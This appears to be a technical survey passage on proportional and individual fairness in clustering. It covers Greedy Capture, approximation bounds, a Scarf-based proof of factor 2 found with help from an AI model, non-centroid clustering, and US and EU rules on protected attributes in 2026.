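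For L1 and L∞, the limit is 1.4. The L∞ example has two groups of five people, far apart, each laid out at (0, 5), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (3, 2) and (−3, 2). With k = 5, one group gets only two centers. If neither center is to the left of x = −0.6, the people at (−1, 0) and (−3, 2) are at least 0.4 and 2.4 from the nearest one. They are 2 apart, so a center between them can bring both closer by a factor of 2.8/2 = 1.4. Similar arguments for other pairs rule out every other placement of the two centers.

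Micha and Shah conjecture that 2/√3 may be achievable for Euclidean distance, where the proven guarantee is still 2.

### Exact proportionality on trees

On a line, an exactly proportional clustering always exists. Micha and Shah extend this to trees, which are networks without loops, such as a river and its tributaries. People live at some of the nodes, any node can be a center, and distance is the number of links between nodes. The algorithm works from the outermost branches inward:

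1. Choose any node as the root.
2. Starting with the nodes farthest from the root, count the remaining people at each node and beyond it.
3. If there are at least n/k, open a center at that node and remove it from the count, along with everything beyond it.
4. If any people are left at the end, open a center at the root.

Suppose one person lives at each of six nodes of a tree and k = 2, so a group needs three people to claim a center. The root has neighbors a and b, with two nodes beyond a and one beyond b. Three people live at a or beyond it, so a gets a center. Only two live at b or beyond it, so the second center goes to the root. A new center beyond a could be closer for at most the two people there, and one on b's branch could be closer for at most the two people on that branch, so neither group is large enough to claim a center.

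In general, if p is the first center on a person's path to the root, a new center can help that person only if it lies beyond p on the same branch and no other center is on the path to it. All members of a blocking coalition would therefore be on a single branch beyond p. But then the first node of that branch would have had at least n/k people, and the algorithm would have opened a center there before reaching p.

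Networks with loops are harder. A fine street grid approximates the L1 plane, so the limit of 1.4 applies to networks in general. One easy case is a connected network with one person at every node and k of at least n/2, where centers can always be placed so that everyone is at most one link from a center. A coalition needs at least two people, and its members could all improve only if they were at distance zero from the same new center, which is impossible with one person per node.

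### When finding a proportional clustering is NP-hard

Checking a given clustering is fast, but Micha and Shah prove that deciding whether an exactly proportional one exists is NP-hard, even when people are points in the plane and the possible centers come from a finite list. Their proof starts from a version of 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds.

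Each variable becomes a row of points, with a person and a possible center at each point. The gaps between points shrink slightly from left to right, so everyone except the last person has their nearest neighbor on their right. Any two people can together claim a center. If neither of two adjacent points has a center, both people would gain from one at the right-hand point, so at least one point in every adjacent pair needs a center. There are only enough centers for half the row, so opening the odd-numbered points can represent true and opening the even-numbered points can represent false. Further rows connect these choices to the conditions.

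Even running Greedy Capture is NP-hard if centers can go anywhere and the number of dimensions is part of the input, because its first step is to find the smallest ball that contains n/k people. In any fixed dimension, that step takes polynomial time. In high dimensions, an approximate version of it gives a factor of 2 + ε.

A random sample can reduce the work further. The sample size that Chen and colleagues proved sufficient grows with the number of possible centers, so it is useless when that number is infinite. Micha and Shah replace it with a sample size of about t·k³·log k/ε² people in t dimensions.

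### Hare and Droop quotas

The threshold for claiming a center can be something other than the Hare quota of n/k people. Kellerhals and Peters point out that real elections more often use the Droop quota, which requires a group to have more than n/(k + 1) people. Scottish council elections use a slightly modified version.

For the bank with 100,000 applicants and ten segments, the Hare quota is 10,000 and the Droop quota is 9,091. Ten separate groups of 9,091 leave 9,090 people, one too few for an eleventh group to claim a center. The Droop quota is the smallest threshold at which separate groups can never claim more centers than there are.

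Droop proportionality is stricter because its lower threshold lets more coalitions object. Greedy Capture still meets it with the same factors, 1 + √2 in general metric spaces and 2 in Euclidean space, because the proofs only require that the algorithm open at most k centers.

The Hare and Droop quotas differ most when there is a single center. Under the Hare quota, a coalition must include everyone, so any center is acceptable unless another is better for every person. Under the Droop quota, any majority can object if another center is better for all of its members.

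### One center against every majority

Researchers in computational geometry had been studying this one-center problem independently. In *On β-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games*, Aronov, de Berg and colleagues (2020) model voters as points who prefer the closer proposal, and look for a proposal that no alternative can defeat. On a line, the median voter's position is such a proposal, but in the plane one almost never exists. They therefore give the proposal an advantage by multiplying every voter's distance to it by a number β of at most 1. If no alternative can then defeat it, it is a β-plurality point.

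Kellerhals and Peters show that a β-plurality point is a 1/β-proportional choice of one center. A proposed center fails to be a β-plurality point exactly when more than half of the voters are more than 1/β times closer to some alternative, and these voters form a blocking coalition under the Droop quota.

Aronov and colleagues show that the best possible factor in the plane is exactly 2/√3. Their lower bound, like Micha and Shah's, comes from an equilateral triangle. To achieve the factor, they find three lines through a point p, at 60 degrees to each other, each with at most half of the voters strictly on either side. For any alternative q, one of these lines has at least half of the voters on it or on the side away from q, and the direction from p to each of these voters is at least 60 degrees from the direction to q. By the law of sines, q is at least √3/2 times as far from these voters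 as p is, so none of them gains by more than a factor of 2/√3.

In three dimensions, the best known factor for one center is √3, or about 1.732. Filtser and Filtser (2020), in *Plurality in Spatial Voting Games with Constant β*, prove a factor of about 1.795 that holds in every dimension. For general metrics, they place the factor between 2 and 1 + √2, the same range as in clustering.

An example for the limit of 2 uses a ring. Suppose three people live at kilometers 0, 4 and 8 of a 12-kilometer ring road, and a park is at kilometer 1. The people at 4 and 8 are 3 and 5 kilometers from it. A park at kilometer 5.5 would be 1.5 and 2.5 kilometers from them, exactly half as far. Wherever the original park is, some two of the three people can halve both their distances with another park between them.

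With one center, proportionality also limits the loss in k-median quality, but with three centers the loss can be unbounded. Kellerhals and Peters prove that a single center with proportionality factor ρ under the Droop quota has a total distance of at most 2ρ + 1 times the minimum.

### Copying a one-center example

Cookson and colleagues prove in their June 2026 paper that an example in which every choice of one center fails under the Droop quota can be turned into one for the Hare quota. Suppose the original has n people and k centers, and ℓ people are enough for a claim under the Droop quota. The new example consists of ℓ copies placed very far apart, with n centers allowed in total. It has nℓ people, so its Hare quota is nℓ/n = ℓ. Giving every copy k + 1 centers would take ℓ(k + 1), which is more than n, so at least one copy gets no more than k. In that copy, ℓ people can object as before.

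With three people and one center, ℓ is 2, so the construction makes two copies and allows three centers. The six-person example from 2019 has this form.

The ring gives a similar result when only people's own locations can be centers. Chen and colleagues had ruled out factors below 1.5 in this case, and Trinh's bachelor's thesis, *Proportionale Clusterings auf Graphen* (2024), raised this bound to 2. Cookson and colleagues give a simpler proof. They put 30% of the people at each of the three main points and spread the other 10% evenly around the ring, so that someone lives close to every place a coalition might choose. Any two of the main points still have a majority. Copying then extends the limit to the Hare quota.

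### The computer search that ruled out factor 2

Because of the copying argument, Cookson and colleagues needed to search only for examples with one center. For a given ρ, they draw an arrow from each possible center to every other that would bring a majority more than ρ times closer. If every center has an outgoing arrow, no choice is ρ-proportional, and the arrows must contain a cycle.

These cycles give a short proof that one center can always achieve 1 + √2. Any two majorities overlap, so for each center c_t in the cycle, someone belongs both to the majority that prefers c_t to the previous center and to the one that prefers the next center to c_t. Let r_t be that person's distance from c_t. The triangle inequality gives

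r_{t+1} < (ρ + 1)/(ρ(ρ − 1)) · r_t.

If ρ is at least 1 + √2, the fraction is at most 1. The distances would then shrink at every step and still return to their starting value, which is impossible.

Cookson and colleagues prove that an example with m possible centers never needs people at more than m locations. A mixed-integer program can then search for examples by deciding who belongs to which majority and looking for distances that fit. With three or four possible centers, the lowest factor that can always be achieved is 2. It rises to 2.0775 with five and 2.1019 with six.

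Beyond six centers, the program became too slow. The researchers then chose the majorities by hand, which left only a linear program for the distances. They found an example with 37 possible centers in which no choice achieves a factor below 2.1508. A factor of 2 therefore cannot be guaranteed in general metrics, and the best guarantee lies between 2.1508 and 2.4142.

### Factor 2 when homes can be centers

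In the 37-center example, people's own locations are not possible centers. In August 2026, Cookson and colleagues proved that if every person's location is a possible center, a factor of 2 is always achievable, even under the Droop quota. The chosen centers can all be people's locations, even though a coalition may object by proposing any possible center.

The first step of the proof is to look for a fractional clustering, which spreads a total of 1 over the possible centers. One whole center corresponds to 1/k. A coalition may propose its own plan, but the plan's total can't exceed the coalition's share of the population. Let δ be the smallest share that any group entitled to a center can have. Each person judges a plan by a radius R, the smallest distance from them within which the plan places at least δ.

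On the ring road with one center, δ is 2/3, because two of the three people are a majority. Each pair could put its 2/3 at the midpoint between its members, which would give both a radius of 2 kilometers. Combining half of each pair's plan puts 1/3 at each of the three midpoints, for a total of 1. Each person belongs to two pairs and so has 2/3 within 2 kilometers, the same radius as in either pair's plan. No coalition can improve on this for all its members.

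Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that if overlapping coalitions' plans can always be combined like this, the game has an outcome no coalition can block. Cookson and colleagues show that fractional clustering meets this condition, because mixing the plans in the right proportions never uses more than a total of 1 and leaves everyone with at least δ within the radius they were promised.

The second step turns the fractions into whole centers:

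1. Sort people by their radius in the unblocked plan, smallest first.
2. Open a center at a person's home if no possible center lies both within their radius and within the radius of someone whose home is already a center.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next person.

The selected people's balls share no possible centers, and each contains an amount of at least δ. The total is 1, so at most 1/δ people are selected, which is less than k + 1. If person i is not selected, some possible center lies within both i's radius and the radius of a selected person j. Since j's radius is no larger than i's, i is at most 2R from j's home.

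Now suppose a coalition entitled to a center could bring all its members more than twice as close by switching to some center y. Each member would then be less than R from y, so the coalition could have improved on the fractional plan for all its members by putting an amount δ on y. This contradicts the choice of that plan.

On the ring road, the procedure opens a park at kilometer 0. The other two people are 4 kilometers away, exactly twice their radius. They could halve their distances by switching to a park at kilometer 6, but cannot do better.

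The theorem also holds when there are infinitely many possible centers. There are only finitely many ways to choose k homes. If every choice failed, we could take the center from one objection to each choice, and the finite version of the theorem would be false for that finite list of centers. The factor of 2 therefore holds for L1 and L∞ when centers can go anywhere.

### How ChatGPT found the proof

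ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated the proofs of the theorem and every supporting lemma. It failed when Cookson and colleagues first asked it for the general theorem, even after many rounds of thinking. They then asked for the one-center case, the β-plurality problem, and it produced a simple proof that rounds the solution of a linear program to a single center.

In the next attempt, the researchers gave the model this proof and asked about the general problem again. They suggested a similar strategy of finding an object that resembles an exactly proportional clustering and then rounding it. This time, the model found the fractional clustering through Scarf's theorem. The researchers verified the proof and rewrote it heavily for clarity, but kept its core arguments.

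### No fast algorithm yet

The proof shows that a 2-proportional clustering exists, but does not provide a fast way to find one. With a finite list of possible centers, rounding a known unblocked plan takes polynomial time. The obstacle is finding the outcome that Scarf's theorem guarantees. In general, this is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Unblocked plans for clustering might still be easier to find than Scarf outcomes in general, but Cookson and colleagues leave this open.

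With one center, none of this matters because a program can test every home. With ten centers and 100,000 people at different locations, it would have more than 10⁴³ sets of homes to test.

Greedy Capture is fast, but an example from Micha and Shah shows that it can't guarantee a factor of 2 when people live on a line and only their homes can be centers. Each of five distant towns has three people at 0, one each at 1, 2 and 2.414, and three just beyond 3.414. With 45 people and k = 9, any five people can claim a center. The algorithm opens a center at 1 in every town, which leaves four centers for five towns, so at least one town gets no second center. In that town, a center at 2.414 would reduce the distance for each of the five people farthest to the right by a factor of at least about 2.414.

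### Bounds by setting

Planners may know only how each person ranks the possible sites, not the distances. Kellerhals and Peters prove that a factor of 2 + √5 (about 4.236) is always achievable from such rankings. Kalaycı, Kempe and Kher had already shown that no method using only rankings can guarantee a smaller factor.

In the table, the first number is the lowest factor researchers have proved is always achievable. For any factor below the second number, there is an example where no clustering achieves it or, for rankings, where no method does. The one-center rows use the Droop quota.

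| Setting | Always achievable | Limit | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric, any possible centers | 2.414 | 2.1508 | Greedy Capture |
| Any metric, every home a possible center | 2 | 2 | Scarf's theorem, no fast algorithm known |
| L1 or L∞ in two or more dimensions, centers anywhere | 2 | 1.4 | Scarf's theorem, no fast algorithm known |
| Euclidean space of two or more dimensions, centers anywhere | 2 | 1.155 | Greedy Capture |
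| Line or tree, centers anywhere on the line or at any node | 1 | 1 | counting people along the line or branches |
| One center anywhere in the plane | 1.155 | 1.155 | three lines at 60 degrees |
| One center anywhere in three-dimensional space | 1.732 | 1.155 | medians of the three coordinates |
| One center anywhere in four or more dimensions | 1.795 | 1.155 | adjusting the center of the smallest ball with half the people |
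| Any metric, only rankings known | 4.236 | 4.236 | a voting rule based on rankings |

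## Entitlements for larger groups, individuals and clusters without centers

The factors in the last table depend only on each person's distance to the nearest center. That measure suits parks, because most people need only one nearby. It suits a citizens' panel less well, because each center is a person with a vote, and a group with half the population would want half the votes.

Exact proportionality under the 2019 definition allows identical groups to receive unequal numbers of centers. Suppose two villages are 100 kilometers apart. Each has six residents, one on the village square and five at the ends of one-kilometer roads that lead to it. The twelve residents choose a panel of six from among themselves, so k = 6 and any two people can claim a center. A panel of one western resident and five eastern residents, including both people who live on the squares, is exactly proportional. In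 the west, everyone is at most one kilometer from a center, and a center at any other home would be closer only for the person who lives there. In the east, only one person is not on the panel, so no two people would both benefit from another center.

### Proportionally Representative Fairness

Aziz and colleagues propose Proportionally Representative Fairness (PRF), which counts nearby centers. It applies to any group of at least ℓ·n/k people and any distance y. If at least ℓ possible centers are within y of every member, then at least ℓ chosen centers must each be within y of at least one member. The closer together the members are, the smaller the distance at which this guarantee applies.

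The six western villagers are enough to claim three centers, and they all live within two kilometers of one another. PRF therefore requires three panel members within two kilometers of a western villager. The lopsided panel has only one, so it fails. A panel with three people from each village, including those on the squares, passes.

If centers can go anywhere, y is instead the largest distance between two members of the group. Some choice of centers always satisfies PRF, even where exact proportionality is impossible. In the earlier example with two distant triangles of people and three centers, placing one center in the middle of each triangle and the third between them satisfies PRF.

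PRF counts a center as near the group even if it is near only one member. A stricter rule would require a single member to have all ℓ centers within y, but Kellerhals and Peters note that sometimes no choice of centers satisfies it.

### Justified representation

Kellerhals and Peters show that PRF, for a finite list of possible centers, is equivalent to a rule from committee elections. In these elections, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and k candidates win. Two rules protect large groups that agree:

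- **Justified representation (JR):** if n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a winner.
- **Proportional justified representation (PJR):** if ℓ·n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, there must be at least ℓ winners whom at least one of these voters approves.

To apply the rules to clustering, Kellerhals and Peters treat each person as approving every possible center within a distance y, and require each rule to hold for every y. They call the resulting rules mJR and mPJR, where m stands for metric. The second, mPJR, is the same as PRF.

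The lopsided panel satisfies mJR because no two people share a possible center at any distance below one kilometer, and at one kilometer or more, everyone has a panel member within that distance. As before, it fails mPJR. For parks, mJR is the more sensible rule, because mPJR can require centers that are nobody's nearest. If thousands of people live in one building, mPJR could require several parks right next to it.

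### Giving everyone a budget for centers

To satisfy PRF, Aziz and colleagues use an algorithm called the Spatial Expanding Approval Rule. Like Greedy Capture, it grows balls around the possible centers, but people spend a budget instead of dropping out after their first center:

1. Give each person a budget of k/n, so that the whole population can pay for k centers at a price of 1 each.
2. Increase the radius of all the balls together.
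3. When the people in the ball around an unopened center have at least 1 left between them, open the center and deduct a total of 1 from their budgets. If several centers qualify, open the one whose people have the most left.
4. Stop when there are k centers.

Each villager starts with 1/2. At a radius of one kilometer, the ball around the western square contains all six villagers, who have 3 between them. The person at the square joins the panel, which uses 1 of the 3. If everyone contributes equally, each villager has 1/3 left. The ball around any other home contains only two people, who have 2/3 together, so it can't fill a seat. At two kilometers, that ball contains the whole village, which has exactly enough left for two more seats. The same happens in the east, so each village gets three seats.

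To prove that this always works, suppose ℓ·n/k people have ℓ possible centers within y of them all. Their budgets add up to at least ℓ. If they had helped to pay for fewer than ℓ centers by the time the radius reached y, they would have at least 1 left and one of their shared centers would still be unopened, so the algorithm would have opened it. They must therefore have helped to pay for at least ℓ centers by then, each within y of a member who contributed.

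Greedy Capture satisfies only mJR. If it opens the western square first, it captures the whole village at once and never opens another center there. It ends with one center in each village and four of the six seats unassigned.

The stronger rule preserves the proportionality guarantee. Kellerhals and Peters show that every choice of centers that satisfies mJR is (1 + √2)-proportional, so both algorithms achieve this factor. The 2019 proof for Greedy Capture used only the fact that the algorithm satisfies mJR.

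If centers can go anywhere, finding the smallest ball is NP-hard, so Aziz and colleagues consider only people's own locations as centers. This guarantees a factor of 3 in polynomial time in any metric, though the algorithm's actual factor can be arbitrarily close to 3. For example, with k = 2 and people at −3, −1, −1, 0, 0.9 and 0.9 on a line, it may choose centers at −3 and 0.9. The three people at −1, −1 and 0 would each be at least 2.7 times closer to a center at −1/3.

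### Judging a panel by the q-th nearest center

People who want several representatives may care about their distance to the second- or third-nearest one. Kellerhals and Peters therefore use a version of the core based on each person's distance to their q-th nearest center. A group of ℓ·n/k people may propose up to ℓ centers, and the group blocks if its proposal would make this distance more than ρ times smaller for every member. For q = 3, the lopsided panel does very badly, because the western villagers could choose three of their own people and cut the distance to their third-nearest center from about 100 kilometers to at most two.

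Any choice of centers that satisfies PRF keeps this factor to at most 5, for every q at once. To see why, let each member of a coalition mark their q nearest proposed centers. There are at most ℓ proposed centers, so at least one of them, c, gets q·n/k marks or more. Consider only the people who marked c. Let f be the one farthest from c and i any other. Write a and b for the distances from f and i to their q-th nearest proposed centers. By the triangle inequality, i's q nearest proposed centers are within a + 2b of everyone who marked c. PRF then requires q chosen centers within a + 2b of someone in this group, which gives two bounds:

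- f's q-th nearest chosen center is at most 3a + 2b away.
- i's q-th nearest chosen center is at most 2a + 3b away.

Therefore f can gain by a factor of at most 3 + 2b/a and i by a factor of at most 3 + 2a/b, and the smaller of these bounds is never above 5.

### Auditing and misreporting

PRF probably has no fast exact check, so He and colleagues suggest mPJR+, a stricter rule that is easier to check. Under mPJR+, a group of ℓ·n/k people is entitled to ℓ centers within distance y if they are all within y of a single unopened center, whereas PRF requires them to be within y of ℓ possible centers. The budget algorithm also satisfies mPJR+. A polynomial-time check exists but is too slow for large datasets, and a simpler one takes time proportional to 2^k, so it is practical only for a few centers.

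The faster audit mentioned earlier tests only the closest groups that are large enough around each unopened center. A clustering that passes it satisfies mPJR+ up to a factor of 3 in distance.

Aziz and colleagues also prove that under every algorithm that satisfies PRF, people can sometimes gain by lying about their location, even with only two centers. They count a lie as successful only if it shortens the person's distance to the nearest, second-nearest or some further center and lengthens none of these distances.

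### A center in everyone's neighborhood

Individual fairness gives a guarantee to each person instead of each large group. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, motivate it with the example of placing hospitals. City residents can reasonably expect a hospital within a mile, but rural residents can't. The k-center objective ignores this difference because it compares everyone's distance on the same scale.

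Individual fairness instead compares each person's distance with their neighborhood radius, that of the smallest ball around them with at least n/k people, including themselves. As before, β is the largest multiple of this radius that it allows. The centers have to be people's locations. The following algorithm achieves a factor of 2 in any metric:

1. Make the remaining person with the smallest neighborhood radius a center.
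2. Remove everyone whose distance to this center is at most the sum of their own radius and the center's.
3. Repeat until nobody is left.

The balls around the chosen centers don't overlap, and each contains at least n/k people, so there are at most k centers. When the algorithm removes a person, the new center's radius is no larger than theirs, so that person is within twice their own radius of the center.

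No algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 in every metric. Suppose twelve people live at the corners of three distant square blocks with sides of length 1, distances follow the streets, and k = 4. Everyone's neighborhood radius is 1, because the ball must contain three people and each person has two neighbors at that distance. At least one block gets no more than one center, so someone there is at least two units from the nearest center. With straight-line distances, the same example rules out only factors below √2, and in 2024 Kellerhals and Peters still listed it as open whether a factor below 2 is possible in Euclidean space. A factor of 1 is always achievable on a line, but in general, deciding whether it is achievable is NP-complete.

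Jung and colleagues also tested a version that searches for the lowest workable factor between 1 and 2. On address data from Fairfax County, Virginia, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, it achieved a better fairness factor and divided people more evenly among the centers than standard algorithms for k-center, k-median and k-means.

Like proportionality, individual fairness does not measure how many centers a group has. Every villager in the earlier example has a neighborhood radius of one kilometer and a panel member within that distance, so the lopsided panel is 1-individually fair.

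### How individual fairness and proportionality imply each other

The two-way link that Kellerhals and Peters proved has these constants if every person's location is a possible center:

| If a clustering is | it is also | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-proportional | (1 + ρ)-individually fair | none |
| β-individually fair | (1 + β)-proportional | all possible centers are people's locations |
| β-individually fair | 2β-proportional | other locations are possible too |

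The first two rows follow from the same argument as the earlier lemma about the linear program's proximity constraint.

For the third row, suppose at least n/k people want to switch to a center y. If nobody lives at y, individual fairness does not require a chosen center near it, so we apply individual fairness to a member of the group instead. Let f be the member farthest from y, at distance r. All the members are within 2r of f, so f's neighborhood radius is at most 2r. Individual fairness then gives f a center within 2βr, so switching to y reduces f's distance by a factor of at most 2β.

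The factor 2β cannot be lowered. Suppose four people live at the ends of one-kilometer roads that meet at a square where nobody lives, and the only center is 2β kilometers from each person. With k = 1, a person's neighborhood ball has to contain all four people, so its radius is two kilometers and the clustering is β-individually fair. But a center on the square would be one kilometer from everyone, which is 2β times closer.

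The algorithm of Jung and colleagues is therefore 3-proportional if only people's locations can be centers, and 4-proportional otherwise. Greedy Capture does better on proportionality and no worse on individual fairness. Its proportionality factor of 1 + √2 implies only an individual fairness factor of 2 + √2, but it also satisfies mJR, which directly implies a factor of 2. The n/k people nearest to a person all live within the neighborhood radius r of that person's home, so under mJR at least one of them has a chosen center within r. That center is within 2r of the person.

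*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (2021) describes a local search by Mahabadi and Vakilian that approximates both individual fairness and the k-median, k-means or k-center objective.

### Coalitions that add up their distances

In *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) let a coalition block a clustering if a new center would reduce the members' total distance, even if some of them would have to travel farther. The members who gain could compensate the others.

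This matters in the earlier example of eleven parks, where ten villages of 100 people lie along a road, 10 kilometers apart, and share one park. A park in the first village is acceptable under the 2019 definition, because a coalition would need all 1,000 villagers and those in the first village have nothing to gain from moving it. But the distances from all the villagers to the park add up to 45,000 kilometers, compared with 25,000 if it were in the fifth village, so together they can block the first location.

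The stricter rule is often impossible to satisfy exactly. Suppose four people live one unit apart from each other and k = 2. The two people without a center at home are a total distance of 2 from their nearest centers. A center at either of their homes would reduce that total to 1.

Allowing a larger improvement in distance does not solve the problem, even on a line. Put ten people at each of the points 1, 2, …, 11, with ten centers, so any eleven people can claim a center. At least one point has no center within half a unit, so the ten people there have a total distance of at least 5. Together with one person from a neighboring point, they could move to a center at their own point and reduce their total distance to 1, at most a fifth of what it was. With k + 1 points of k people each, this factor grows in proportion to √n. In general metrics, Li and colleagues prove that Greedy Capture keeps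 the factor to at most 2⌈n/k⌉ + 1, where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. This bound is 20,001 for the bank's ten segments and 100,000 applicants.

The coalition in this example reaches the threshold only by adding a person who has little or nothing to gain. Li and colleagues therefore also consider raising the threshold to γ·n/k people. On lines and trees, γ = 2 is the smallest value that always rules out blocking coalitions. In general metrics, raising the threshold alone helps little, because γ may have to be at least k/2, which would require a coalition to include at least half of the population.

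Combining the two relaxations gives constant factors in any metric. The table shows the largest factor by which a coalition could still reduce its total distance. The better figures, from Kellerhals and Peters, follow the formula 2γ/(γ − 1) and hold for any clustering that satisfies mJR.

| Threshold as a multiple of n/k | Li and colleagues | Kellerhals and Peters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23 | 22 |
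| 1.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |

The proof orders the coalition's members by their distance from the proposed center y, nearest first. Let r be the distance of the member in position n/k. mJR guarantees that at least one of the n/k members nearest to y has a chosen center within r. The proof then removes that member, adds the next one in the order, and repeats the step with the new member's distance as r. Each removed member's distance to its nearest chosen center is therefore at most the r for that step, and each r is a different member's distance from y.

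Fewer than n/k members are left at the end. Each of them could reach a chosen center through y, which adds at most 2r to their distance from y. In a coalition well above the threshold, many members are at least r from y, so these additions are small compared with the total distance.

### Clusters without centers

Sometimes clusters have no centers, and people care about who else is in their cluster. For example, organizations that train a shared model want partners with similar data. In *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, a group of at least n/k people can block a clustering if each of them would be more than ρ times better off in a cluster made up of just that group.

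If preferences can be arbitrary, no finite factor is always achievable. Suppose four people form two clusters. A most wants to be paired with B, B with C, and C with A. None of the three wants a third person in the cluster, and nobody wants to be with D. If A and B form a pair, C is left with D, so B and C would both rather be with each other. The same problem arises if B is paired with C, or C with A.

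Caragiannis and colleagues therefore focus on preferences based on distance. They adapt Greedy Capture by growing balls around people and closing each cluster as soon as it has n/k members. They close clusters because each new member could make the cluster worse for the others, whereas a ball around a park can keep growing without harming anyone. For the same reason, nobody can switch clusters at the end.

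If each person cares about the distance to the farthest member of their cluster, this algorithm guarantees a factor of 2. Let i be the first member of a coalition to enter a cluster, and let R be the radius of the ball that formed it. Everyone in that cluster is within 2R of i. The whole coalition was still available at that point, so if all its members had been less than R from i, the algorithm would have formed a cluster around i earlier. The coalition's farthest member is therefore at least R from i, so joining the coalition can reduce i's distance to the farthest member by a factor of at most 2.

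If people care about their average distance to the other members, the guarantee is only a factor of 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3, or 19,997 for the bank. It is this weak because the average in i's current cluster may be almost 2R, while the average in the coalition could be as low as R divided by the number of members, if all but one of them live right next to i. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a factor below 1.366 is not always achievable, but they leave open whether any constant factor is.

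An alternative, fully justified representation, counts fewer objections by letting a coalition block only if every member would be better off than its best-off member is now. A clustering that meets this requirement exactly always exists, even for arbitrary preferences. An algorithm can find one by repeatedly forming the group of at least n/k remaining people whose worst-off member is best off. When the first member of a would-be coalition enters a cluster, the whole coalition is still available, so nobody in that cluster is worse off than the coalition's worst-off member would be. Finding such groups is NP-hard, but the adapted Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 for distance to the farthest member and 4 for average distance.

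### Nine people who cannot settle into three clusters

Caragiannis and colleagues could not determine whether the core is ever empty when each person's loss is the distance to the farthest member of their cluster. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025) showed that it can be in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*. Their example has nine people and three clusters, and any three people can leave together. P and Q are each a pair of people who live at the same point, and a, b, c and g are single people. The ninth person lives extremely far from everyone else.

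| Possible trio | Farthest distance | Who would rather be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| P and a | 1.149 | a, for a distance of 1 with b and g |
| P and c | 1.320 | P, for 1.149 with a |
| Q and c | 1.516 | c, for 1.320 with P |
| Q and b | 1.741 | Q, for 1.516 with c |
| a, b and g | 2, but 1 for a | b, for 1.741 with Q |

The preferences form a cycle, and each step reduces the distance by the same factor, 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. The remote person takes up one of the three clusters, because anyone who shares it would be much better off leaving. Bredereck and colleagues check every way of dividing the others and find that one of these trios can always leave, with each member at least 1.149 times better off. The example extends to any larger number of clusters. Using a computer search, they also find nine points in the Euclidean plane that rule out factors below 1.138. The best achievable factor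 for the farthest member therefore lies between 1.149 and 2.

### Caring about both the center and the members

Students in project groups may care about both their topic and their teammates. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* models this as the sum of a student's distance to the center, here the topic, and their distance to the farthest member of the group. The two distances can come from different metrics, since close friends may like very different topics.

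Neither version of Greedy Capture works for such preferences. The version for centers lets people move to the nearest center at the end, which can make a cluster worse for the people already in it. The version without centers ignores how well a center suits the group.

Cookson, Shah and Yu prove that a factor of 3 is still always achievable, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 3 + 2√3, or about 6.46. If both distances come from the same metric and the farthest member has weight λ, the achievable factor is the smaller of 3 and 2/λ, which is 2.5 when λ is 0.8.

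They also show that with two metrics, a factor below 2 is sometimes impossible. The 2026 example with 37 possible centers raises this lower bound to 2.1508, because the model includes people who care only about the center.

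## Fair clustering when group membership is unknown or cannot be used

A bank can balance the sexes across its segments only if it knows every applicant's sex and may use it. Balance methods take five things for granted about a protected attribute:

- The data include it for everyone.
- The records are correct.
- It sorts people into categories. Age, for example, has to become a set of age groups, so a 29-year-old may count as being as different from a 30-year-old as from an 80-year-old.
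- Someone has chosen in advance which groups to protect.
- The law allows the organization to use it.

The first assumption is a problem for group fairness in general. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that the usual measures of group fairness require complete demographic information both to build a system and to evaluate it.

### Explicit use of a protected attribute

The method of Chierichetti and colleagues has to use protected attributes explicitly, although this conflicts with the doctrine behind it. Mantuano and colleagues agree that simply deleting the attribute is generally ineffective.

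An applicant's offer can depend on the applicants' recorded sexes even if the bank uses sex only to form the segments and bases its offers on the segment alone. In the earlier example of two women at 0 and 1 and two men at 10 and 11, the best balanced clustering pairs 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. If the person at 1 were a man and the person at 10 a woman, it would pair 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. The applicant at 10 would then share a segment with 11 instead of 0 and might get a different offer, although nobody's finances had changed.

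Auditing is easier to defend. Measuring the balance of a finished colorblind clustering also requires everyone's sex, but it does not change anyone's segment.

### US and EU rules in late 2026

US federal agencies are giving up disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 asked them not to enforce disparate-impact rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department said in June 2026 it was rescinding its rule. The Education Department followed in July. It will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*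 (2026). The EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines behind the 80% rule has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Agency decisions like this one do not repeal any statute, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into employment law. But they weaken the legal case for balancing clusters, and the objection to explicitly using race or sex remains.

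Demographic data may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly workforce reports it has required from larger employers since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

EU law restricts the data more tightly but makes an exception for correcting bias. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. These providers may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting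 the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

### Balance in expectation

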